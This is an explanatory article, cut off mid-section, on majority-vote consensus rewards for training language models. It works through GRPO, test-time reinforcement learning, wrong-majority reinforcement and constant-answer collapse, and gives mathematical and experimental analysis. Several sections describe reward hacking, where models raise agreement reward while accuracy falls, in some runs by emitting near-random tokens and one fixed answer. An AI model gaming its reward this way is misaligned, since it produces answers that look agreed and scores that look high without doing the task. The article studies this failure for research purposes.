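# Consensus rewards in language-model reinforcement learning: when rewarding agreement produces agreed answers instead of correct ones

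## How agreement between samples is turned into a reward

A consensus reward trains a language model by giving a high score to each solution whose final answer matches the most frequent answer among the model's attempts at the same question. This removes the need for an answer key. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming normally relies on a known answer or an automatic test, and both become scarce as questions get harder or more unusual. Measuring agreement requires almost nothing beyond the samples that training already draws.

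A model can agree with itself and still be wrong, in which case training on agreement might only make it more consistently wrong. Researchers have studied this mostly with open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, where the final answer is a number or short expression that a program can compare across samples.

### Training on groups of sampled solutions

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning adjusts those parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In one training step, the current model generates several solutions, called rollouts, to the same question. These rollouts form a group. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, called its reward. A gold reward, for instance, is 1 if the final answer matches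 a known correct one and 0 otherwise. The training program raises the probability of rollouts that score above their group's average, lowers the probability of the rest, and samples again from the updated model.

The size and direction of the push on a rollout is its advantage. Many of the experiments on consensus rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For rollout i in a group with rewards r, the advantage is

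A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets this same number, so a solution with a muddled middle and a correct ending earns credit for the muddle too. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory the second network would occupy, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

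Only differences in reward within a group matter under this formula. If all rollouts for a question earn 1, or all earn 0, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing to that step. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences, so a small bonus can have a large effect when it is the only part of the reward that varies within a group.

Two devices restrain the update, one of which is clipping the importance ratio. This ratio is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It starts at 1 and drifts if the program makes several updates from the same rollouts. GRPO multiplies the advantage by this ratio but clips the ratio at 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small constant, so that a token whose probability has already moved that far in the favoured direction is not pushed further. *Wrong Votes, Right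 Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that the clip has no effect on the first update after sampling. The DeepSeekMath training run made only one update per round of sampling, so the clip should have had no effect at any point in that run.

The other device is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty's weight varies a lot. For example, it is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and zero in the training runs of Wilson and colleagues. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference, while clipping limits how fast it changes, and neither uses any information about which answer is correct.

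### Why agreement can stand in for correctness

Correct solutions to a mathematics problem all reach the same answer, but mistakes can produce many different ones. If errors are spread out in this way, the most frequent answer is more likely to be correct than the answer from a single attempt.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and each wrong answer in at most 5%. A single attempt is usually wrong, but across 64 attempts the right answer averages about 19 votes and no wrong answer averages more than about three. If one wrong answer instead appears in 40% of attempts, it will usually get the most votes, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more likely.

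*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to use the idea on a large scale, though without any training. Its method, self-consistency decoding, samples 40 solutions, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that PaLM-540B had assigned to the solution gave 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model gave its good and bad solutions similar probabilities.

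The assumption is still used, including outside text. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) states the same premise, that correct answers recur while errors scatter, for outputs that are points, paths and image regions. Its method applies the premise cautiously, requiring nine of ten rollouts to agree before it accepts a consensus.

The premise is weaker when errors may share a cause. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a majority that reflects a systematic bias, and warns that the correct answer is not always the most frequent one, especially on complex tasks. The premise is also weaker when a question has too few possible answers for errors to scatter. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) asked several models yes/no questions about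 the order of named people, wording each question in two equivalent ways. With eight people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers 75.3% of the time. Averaged over all the lengths they tried, its agreement was no higher than a shared leaning towards "yes" or "no" would produce.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Self-consistency decoding leaves the model as it was. Later work fine-tuned models on solutions that had won the vote, typically for one round or a few. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, put the vote inside the reinforcement-learning loop. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) works as follows:

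1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question whose answer nobody has supplied.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and takes the most frequent one, y, as the pseudo-label, meaning an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
3. Each rollout whose answer equals y gets reward 1. The others get 0.
4. The program keeps 32 of the 64 rollouts, computes their GRPO advantages and updates the model.
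5. The changed model votes again the next time the question comes up.

A rollout with final answer ŷ_i receives the reward R(ŷ_i, y) = 1 if ŷ_i = y, and 0 otherwise, where y is the majority answer. The gold reward is the same except that y is the true answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed nearly the same method at the same time and called it Self-Rewarded Training. Their version uses the same 32 rollouts to determine the majority answer and to train the model, and it leaves rollouts without a readable answer out of the vote.

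Zuo and colleagues lead with AIME 2024, a difficult competition set, on which the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single sampled answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the same model's pass@1 rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the figures are 50.6% and 84.2%. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate than the starting model's majority votes, which one would expect to be the upper limit for a model that learns from its own votes. The starting model's maj@64, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples, was 66.4%. Training raised it to 85.2%, according to the numbers Wilson and colleagues cite.

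The model trained on the same 500 questions it was then tested on, though without their answers, so the 83.4% score measures adaptation to a known set of questions. Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, which is evidence against mere memorisation. They also trained on the 500 questions with the true answers, and the accuracy curve was close to TTRL's. This similarity is the paper's strongest evidence that consensus can substitute for true answers, at least for this model and these questions.

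It is less clear how much new mathematics the model learned. The developer's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 3.1 million labelled examples, scored 83.6% with greedy decoding, almost exactly the same as the model trained with TTRL. The gain may therefore come largely from abilities that the base model already had but rarely showed. Response lengths also suggest this. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 2,339 tokens per response to 624, under a cap of 3,072, so some of the early failures were probably solutions that reached the cap before they were finished.

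Gains were also smaller where the starting model was weaker relative to the task. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 45.4 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and by 16.8 points on the hardest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

### Agreement as the only reward, as a gate, or as an extra term

In TTRL agreement is the whole reward. If the vote goes wrong, nothing else in the score can correct it.

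Agreement can also act as a gate that decides which rollouts are eligible for some other bonus. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, wanted to tell apart solutions that end in the same answer, and used the reward

R_i = 2g_i − 1 + λb_i

Here g_i is 1 if the rollout gave the majority answer and 0 if not, so agreement earns 1 and disagreement −1. The bonus b_i reflects a property of the reasoning text, such as how confident the model's token probabilities were, relative to the other agreeing rollouts. Agreement also gates the bonus, so dissenting rollouts get none. With λ = 0.1 and b_i clipped to ±0.5, the bonus can shift a reward by at most 0.05, so an agreeing rollout always scores higher than a dissenting one. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) similarly uses the vote to set a rollout's status, then uses a measure of novelty to adjust credit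 only between rollouts of equal status. When the majority is wrong, a gate like Gwak and Ritter's gives the bonus only to wrong solutions.

The remaining arrangement adds agreement to a reward that already contains the correct answer. An auxiliary reward is a secondary term of this kind, usually with a small weight. Jiang and Zhai use

r = correct + λ · max(0, agree − chance), with λ = 1/2

Subtracting the chance level matters on the yes/no questions, where two random answers agree half the time. A wrong answer can still earn something from the agreement term, but less than half a point, while a correct answer earns a full point for being right. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) prevents this by comparing answers to two versions of the same input and adding its bonus only when both answers are correct and match. This bonus is a consistency reward, a term for any reward for agreement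 between outputs. A consensus reward is a consistency reward that compares final answers to the same question.

### A worked group in which the majority is wrong

A model is asked, "A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. What percentage of the original price remains?" The correct answer is 96, but it is easy to assume that the two changes cancel and answer 100. Suppose eight rollouts give the answers below.

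| Rollout | Final answer | Gold reward | Gold advantage | Consensus reward | Consensus advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | 96 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 6 | 96 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 104 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 8 | 120 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |

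The majority answer is 100, with three votes out of eight. Under the gold reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73. Under the consensus reward, rollouts 1, 3 and 5 get a positive advantage, and the two correct rollouts get the same negative advantage as the rollouts that answered 80, 104 and 120. If the majority answer had been correct, the two reward columns would have been identical. Wilson and colleagues base their analysis on the fact that the gold and consensus updates differ only because of questions whose majority answer is wrong.

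Even in this group, the consensus reward is correct for three rollouts, the strays, whose answers are wrong and receive 0. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose pseudo-reward equals the reward a correct label would have given, is therefore 3/8. It is higher when the wrong answers are more varied. If two rollouts had answered 100, one had answered 96 and the other five had each given a different wrong answer, the most common answer would still be wrong, but reward accuracy would be 5/8.

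Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "Lucky Hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on problems that are too hard for majority voting to answer correctly. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet reward accuracy was 92%. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the base model's predictions, so even when the label was wrong, most wrong rollouts didn't match it and correctly received zero reward. But the 92% makes the rewards look somewhat better than they are, because it consists largely of zeros that wrong rollouts would have received under any label. When a group's majority answer is wrong, every rollout in it with a positive advantage is also wrong, however high the reward accuracy.

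### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal criterion. Let J_1 be the expected score of a policy (for language models, the model's way of answering) under the proxy reward, and J_2 its expected score under the true one. The pair of rewards is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

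J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. For example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, even though the owner prefers the second outcome because it leaves two rooms clean instead of one.

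A consensus reward easily meets the criterion. If one model correctly answers the price question with 96 in 60% of attempts and gives various wrong answers otherwise, while another always answers 100, the second model earns a higher consensus reward (1 versus about 0.6) but a lower gold reward (0 versus 0.6).

But almost every proxy reward is hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the comparison covers all stochastic policies, only trivial pairs of rewards are unhackable, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the standard as far too restrictive for that reason. Calling consensus rewards hackable therefore says very little about them. It is more useful to ask whether training moves a model from π to π′. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, restate the criterion in terms of training, so that reward hacking occurs if the model has higher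 reward and lower correctness at some point in a run than it had at an earlier point.

They also prove that if an imperfect checker accepts some wrong answers, no one can detect this from the record of prompts, samples and rewards. Their proof assumes a fixed checker, whereas a majority vote changes as the model changes. The reasoning still seems to apply, because the vote is computed without using the correct answer. A rising consensus reward looks the same whether the agreed answers are right or wrong.

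Over-optimisation is the related idea of training on an imperfect reward past the point where true performance peaks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve. They let a large reward model play the part of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

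R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. The peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a proxy with a smaller β allows more training before the decline begins.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not raise that peak. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their proxy was also a separate, fixed network, whereas a consensus reward comes from the model being trained. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the same formula, even if the rise and fall are similar.

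### Wrong-majority reinforcement and constant-answer collapse

Training on agreement can end in wrong agreement by two quite different routes.

Wrong-majority reinforcement happens on individual questions. In the price example, the wrong answer, 100, wins the first vote, the update makes it more probable, and the next group of samples is likely to contain more of it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop, in which the popular false answer gains vote share from round to round. In the idealised update that *SIMIT* (2026) analyses, a wrong majority also leaves the correct answer less probable than it was at the start. Overall accuracy can still rise while the model becomes more likely to give the wrong price, because other questions in the same training run may have correct majorities and improve.

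Constant-answer collapse affects the model as a whole, including its answers to questions on which the vote had been correct from the beginning. Shafayat and colleagues inspected outputs after a long run had gone wrong and found strings of near-random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. They attribute this to the reward, since a model that responds identically to everything always agrees with itself and earns the maximum. A model that gives one fixed answer per question, right or wrong, also earns the maximum, but giving the same answer to every question is easier because it requires no mathematics.

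A high share of wrong majorities at the start therefore does not by itself predict collapse, and a sudden fall in test accuracy does not show that wrong votes on individual questions caused it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observed one problem without the other in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on single problems with a reward for low uncertainty, which, like a consensus reward, favours answers the model already prefers. In 22 of 25 cases, training strengthened the model's preference for its initial answer without changing whether it was right, and some of those answers were wrong. With a consensus reward and a training set of only 32 questions, the same model reached almost complete agreement and did not collapse in any of three runs.

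## Mathematical analysis: what a consensus reward pushes a model towards

A consensus reward is highest when a model always gives the same answer to a question, whether that answer is right or wrong. Several mathematical analyses examine whether training moves a model towards the right answer or a wrong one, and how quickly.

### Which models earn the maximum

A policy that gives the same response to every input is optimal under a consensus reward, whatever the training algorithm. The simplest argument, from Shafayat and colleagues, is that long training can therefore be expected to end in such a policy. But a huge number of other policies are equally optimal.

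Suppose that 500 questions share the same ten possible answers. A model can settle on one answer per question in 10^500 ways, all of which earn the maximum consensus reward. One of them matches the answer key, and only ten give the same answer to every question. The reward therefore does not rule out a constant answer, but whether the model ends up giving one depends on how its answers change during training.

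A KL penalty is smaller for some of these optima than for others. If a model keeps only those of its original solutions that end in a particular answer, its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/p), where p is the share of attempts in which the starting model gave that answer. The divergence is 0.92 for an answer with a 40% share and 6.9 for one that the starting model gave once in a thousand attempts. The penalty is therefore smaller for each question's original majority answer than for a constant answer such as 0, which the starting model would rarely have given to most questions. With the weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, the two penalties are about 0.001 and 0.007, which are very small compared with a reward of 1.

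### One question with a stable majority

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CoVo training method, analyses how training on a majority-vote reward changes a model's answer to a single question. Its proposition is that gradient ascent on this reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer, y\*, to 1, and that reward hacking follows if y\* is wrong. The paper calls this "model collapse", but because the analysis concerns one question at a time, it describes wrong-majority reinforcement rather than constant-answer collapse.

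The proof has three steps:

1. Only y\* earns a reward, so an update never lowers its log-probability. The increase is proportional to p‖∇ log p‖², where p is the probability of y\* and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters.
2. A log-probability cannot exceed 0.
3. A sequence that keeps rising below a ceiling converges, so the log-probability converges to 0 and p converges to 1.

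The last step is a mistake, because a sequence can keep rising below a ceiling of 1 without converging to 1. For example, 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on converges to 0.5. The gap is easy to close because Zhang and colleagues already assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output. For such a policy, p‖∇ log p‖² is at least p(1 − p)², so the increases can't shrink to zero unless p approaches 1. I therefore trust the conclusion for a tabular policy, small steps, a negligible KL penalty and a vote that y\* always wins.

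He and colleagues prove a similar theorem that also gives a speed. They start from the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For a fixed reward, the best policy under this objective has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each solution, multiply it by e^(r/β), where r is the solution's reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a consensus reward, this changes the majority answer's share from p to

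p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40, its odds are 0.67. The first round multiplies them by 2.72, giving odds of 1.81, or a share of 0.64. The share then rises to 0.83 after the second round, 0.93 after the third and 0.97 after the fourth.

The formula contains no term for correctness. If the answer at 0.40 is wrong and the correct answer starts at 0.30, the correct answer's share falls to 0.18 after one round and 0.08 after two. The shares of all the losing answers shrink by the same factor in a given round, so being a close second does not slow the correct answer's decline.

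The theorem assumes majority stability, meaning that the answer that wins the first vote also wins all later ones, and effective learning, meaning that each update raises the majority answer's share. Effective learning is too weak as stated, for the same reason as in the CoVo proof, but the full proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed positive fraction of the distance to the ideal share. If every update covers a tenth of the distance, the first round in the example moves the share from 0.40 to 0.424 instead of 0.64. The share still converges to 1, but much more slowly. The theorem's convergence rate, at which the remaining distance to 1 eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, applies only if every update reaches the ideal share.

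He and colleagues checked both assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The most common answer to each problem started with a share of only 7% to 15%. Its share rose to between 18% and 40% by step 10, between 80% and 91% by step 20, and above 98% by step 50, and the winning answer never changed. This is good evidence that a small plurality can grow into near-certainty on an isolated question, though 1,024 votes make the winner far more stable than the 8 they normally use.

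*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result differently. It treats training without labels as sharpening, which means raising the model's original probabilities to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1. A moderate α makes likely solutions more likely but leaves the others some probability. The paper shows that majority voting amounts to an extreme form of sharpening that drives the model towards its dominant mode.

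### Whether the reference model holds the share back

The theorem's limit of 1 depends on the choice of reference. He and colleagues start each round of their derivation from the current model instead of the original one, so the reference moves with the model it is supposed to restrain.

With a fixed reference, the effect does not compound over rounds, because the best policy in every round is the original model's distribution with the majority answer's odds multiplied once by e^(1/β). In the example with β = 1, the majority answer's share rises to 0.64 and stays there.

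*Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of reinforcement learning with unreliable checkers, helps explain the difference. It treats a KL-penalised step from the current distribution as a multiplicative-weights update, a standard rule that multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. This penalty sets the size of each step but, unlike a penalty for distance from the starting model, doesn't limit how far the model can move over many steps.

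The limit is often so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference. With the weight from *DeepSeekMath*, β = 0.04, the factor e^(1/β) is about 72 billion. For an answer that starts at a share of 0.40, the ideal share would then differ from 1 by about two parts in a hundred billion, even with a fixed reference. Limiting that share to 0.90 would require a β of about 0.38.

GRPO weakens the restraint further, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences for a correctness reward with a fixed reference. The same formula applies to a consensus reward for as long as the majority answer stays the same, since the reward is then also a fixed division of solutions into 1s and 0s. If p₀ is the starting share and p the current one, the next share is

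p′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε))))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. As p approaches 1, the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) shrinks, so the scaled reward grows relative to the penalty. The table compares the three cases for β = 1, with ε small enough to ignore.

| Round | Reference renewed each round | Fixed reference | Fixed reference with GRPO scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
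| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

In the last column, the share ends up indistinguishable from 1. If β is doubled to 2, the share instead settles at about 0.66. Mroueh proves that the share always settles above its starting value, which is helpful when the rewarded answer is correct but harmful when it isn't.

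A fixed reference can stop a wrong majority from taking over completely, but in this example only if the penalty weight is above 1, at least 25 times the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. I don't expect the penalties in common use to prevent a complete takeover. They may still slow it, because real updates move only part of the way to the ideal share.

### More votes make a wrong majority more certain

The majority answer is less stable in the small groups that most training uses. In the price example, 100 got three votes out of eight and the correct answer, 96, got two. If those proportions are the model's true probabilities, 96 will get more votes than 100 in about a quarter of new groups of eight, and the reward for those steps would favour the correct answer.

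Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of luck from the model's underlying preference. They assume that a question has two possible answers and that the number of rollouts, m, is odd, so that no vote is tied. Let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is correct. A pseudo-label can then be wrong for two reasons:

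- **Population-majority bias.** The model's most probable answer is wrong, which happens when ρ is below 1/2. Write B = 1 in this case and B = 0 otherwise.
- **Finite-rollout variation.** The sampled majority differs from the model's most probable answer. Write V for the probability of this.

The probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When the model's preferred answer is correct, U = V, and the label is wrong only through bad luck. When the preferred answer is wrong, U = 1 − V, and the label is correct only through good luck. Wang and colleagues also bound the amount of luck:

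V ≤ exp(−2m|ρ − 1/2|²)

This shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. More rollouts therefore help on questions the model tends to get right and hurt on questions it tends to get wrong.

The table below is for a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, giving the same wrong answer the other 60%. The middle column gives the exact binomial probability that the vote picks the wrong answer, and the last column gives the lower bound on that probability.

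| Rollouts | Probability of a wrong label | Minimum from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 5 | 68% | 10% |
| 25 | 85% | 39% |
| 65 | 95% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 87% |

The bound is loose, but the direction of the effect is clear. Increasing the number of rollouts from 5 to 65 cuts the chance of a correct label from 32% to 5% on a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, and cuts the chance of a wrong label by the same amount on one it answers correctly 60% of the time. As the number of rollouts grows, the share of wrong labels across a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, and further sampling cannot reduce it below that.

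These questions cannot be identified from the votes, so Wang and colleagues do not try to correct population-majority bias. Their method only makes cautious updates when the vote is close.

The two-answer assumption makes a 40% probability of the correct answer look worse than it often is, because the correct answer would still win comfortably if the errors were spread across many different answers. The standard extension of the bound to more than two answers treats each rival separately, replacing |ρ − 1/2| with half the difference between the leading answer's probability and the rival's.

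The decomposition also holds the model fixed, so it describes the labels in only one training step. Over many steps, luck could matter more than the formula implies, because the result of an early vote changes the probabilities for the next one. With five rollouts, a correct answer with a probability of 40% wins about one vote in three, and a few early wins might raise it above 50%. Similarly, a few early losses might push a correct answer that starts at 60% below 50%. The theorem of He and colleagues excludes both possibilities by assuming that the winner never changes.

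### Unequal pushes on supporters and dissenters

The probability of a wrong label does not say how hard a training step pushes on each rollout. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, work this out for GRPO as part of the case for their own method, which asks a theorem prover to check the winning answer. If a share v of the group gave the majority answer, the mean reward is v and the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)). The advantages are therefore

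supporter: +√((1 − v)/v)

dissenter: −√(v/(1 − v))

For a group of 16 rollouts this gives the following values.

| Supporters | Dissenters | Advantage of each supporter | Advantage of each dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| 12 | 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 1 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | none |

When 15 of 16 rollouts agree, training pushes the one that disagrees down 15 times as hard as it pushes each of the others up. If only that rollout is correct, a gold reward would give it +3.87 and each of the others −0.26, while the consensus reward gives the same values with the signs reversed.

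Mroueh derives the same two expressions for a correctness reward, where v is the share of correct rollouts, so the imbalance does not come from voting. A strong push against the last few wrong answers is desirable with a correctness reward, but a consensus reward may apply that push to a correct answer.

The reward also doesn't depend on how the minority votes are split. In the first row of the table, each of the seven minority samples gets −1.13 whether they all gave the same answer or seven different ones. Seven votes for the same answer suggest a serious alternative, while seven different answers suggest mistakes, but GRPO receives the same rewards in both cases. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes this loss of information its first objection to majority voting.

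Chen and colleagues argue that the dissenters' penalty diverges as v approaches 1, and that this suppresses exploration until the model's outputs collapse to a single mode. The algebra is right for a continuous v, but in a group of G rollouts the largest value of v below 1 is (G − 1)/G. The penalty is therefore strong but bounded, with a maximum of √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 rollouts, 5.57 for 32 and 7.94 for 64.

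The total push also gets weaker as agreement grows. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total upward push equals the total downward push. In the table, each total falls from 7.9 with nine supporters to 3.9 with fifteen, and to zero when all sixteen agree. Groups with any dissent also become rarer. If the model gives the majority answer 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 are unanimous and contribute nothing. I therefore read the asymmetry more as an explanation of how training removes the last minority answers than as evidence of a runaway process.

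Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the process going for longer. Without it, a supporter's advantage would be 1 − v and a dissenter's −v, so with 15 of 16 solutions in agreement, both advantages would be about a quarter as large. Clipping makes less difference. As Chen and colleagues point out, it leaves the sign of the advantage unchanged, so it can limit how far repeated updates move a dissenting solution but cannot reverse the direction of those updates.

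Once all 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, the consensus reward stops making the error worse but does nothing to undo it. Any correction would have to come from training on other questions or from another term in the reward, such as an exploration bonus.

### What changes when a model trains on many questions

All of these analyses except the argument of Shafayat and colleagues treat each question separately. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume a tabular policy, in which changing the probability of an output for one question has no direct effect on any other question. Mroueh optimises over all possible policies, which has the same consequence. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change its answers to the others.

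Taken at face value, the single-question theorem predicts that training will usually improve accuracy. If every question converges to its first majority answer, single-answer accuracy ends up equal to the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-answer accuracy. TTRL exceeded that level on MATH-500, where the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on at least about 94 of the 500 questions, so the assumption of a stable majority, which held on four isolated problems, clearly failed there.

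The theorem also cannot account for constant-answer collapse. In the idealised update, every answer except a question's own majority answer loses probability in every round, so a constant answer could take over only on questions where it was the most popular answer from the start. Solutions that end in the majority answer also keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the update should not degrade their text. Shafayat and colleagues instead found near-random tokens before the repeated answer, so the theorem does not describe how their model changed.

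In another experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions, fixed the majority answers as labels, and made 1,024 updates without voting again. The consensus reward reached 1.0, which they take as confirmation that training can reach the formula's end point. But accuracy on three separate competition sets, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, fell to zero. If the answer probabilities for each question were independent of those for other questions, this training would have left those three scores unchanged.

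## Long training runs: early gains followed by decline

Training on a consensus reward often raises accuracy for a few hundred steps and then lowers it. Several research groups have continued such runs well past the peak, so we know fairly well when the decline usually starts, but its cause is harder to establish.

### Self-Rewarded Training on three sets of problems

Shafayat and colleagues ran Self-Rewarded Training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three training sets. One held 12,000 problems from MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, and another held 919 problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023. The third, DAPO, is a harder set of 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition math training. Each step used 16 questions with 32 rollouts per question. For comparison, they trained the model on the same questions with a gold reward. They averaged each version's pass@1 scores on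 AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

At its peak, Self-Rewarded Training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets. With MATH and AIME, it matched the best score from gold-reward training. With DAPO, the two methods improved at a similar rate at first. Self-Rewarded Training then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around three quarters of the accuracy that gold-reward training eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed, while gold-reward training continued to improve slowly.

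At 16 questions per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. The decline therefore began roughly halfway through the first pass, before the model had seen any question twice, so overfitting to repeated questions can't explain it.

The runs differed in length, which makes it hard to conclude that MATH and AIME are safer than DAPO. Ten passes through AIME take only about 570 steps, barely enough to reach the point where accuracy peaked on DAPO. The MATH run also collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues continued it for more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps, and *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes sharp declines under majority voting for three other Qwen models trained on MATH. Harder questions may still make the decline come sooner, since the MATH run lasted more than twice as long as the DAPO run. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, behaved similarly, collapsing on DAPO, staying stable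 on MATH and giving mixed results on AIME.

As accuracy fell on DAPO, the consensus reward and the model's KL divergence from its starting point suddenly jumped, despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) instead of GRPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. Collapse therefore does not require the extra weight that GRPO gives to nearly unanimous groups.

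### Stopping at the peak

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues chose the stopping point by measuring accuracy on a held-out 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions with correct answers. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the model they chose was close to the best on all of them.

Early stopping again requires an answer key, though collecting 170 answers takes far less work than collecting 17,000. It also can't provide the further gains that gold-reward training made after Self-Rewarded Training had peaked.

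A developer with no correct answers to check against could watch for a jump in the consensus reward or the KL divergence. But on DAPO, the jump came only once accuracy was already falling, so the developer would need a saved earlier version of the model to return to. A gradual decline might not produce a jump.

### Settings that bring the decline forward or delay it

He et al. studied a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also trained on DAPO. They used GRPO with 64 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. One pass through the data took about 270 steps.

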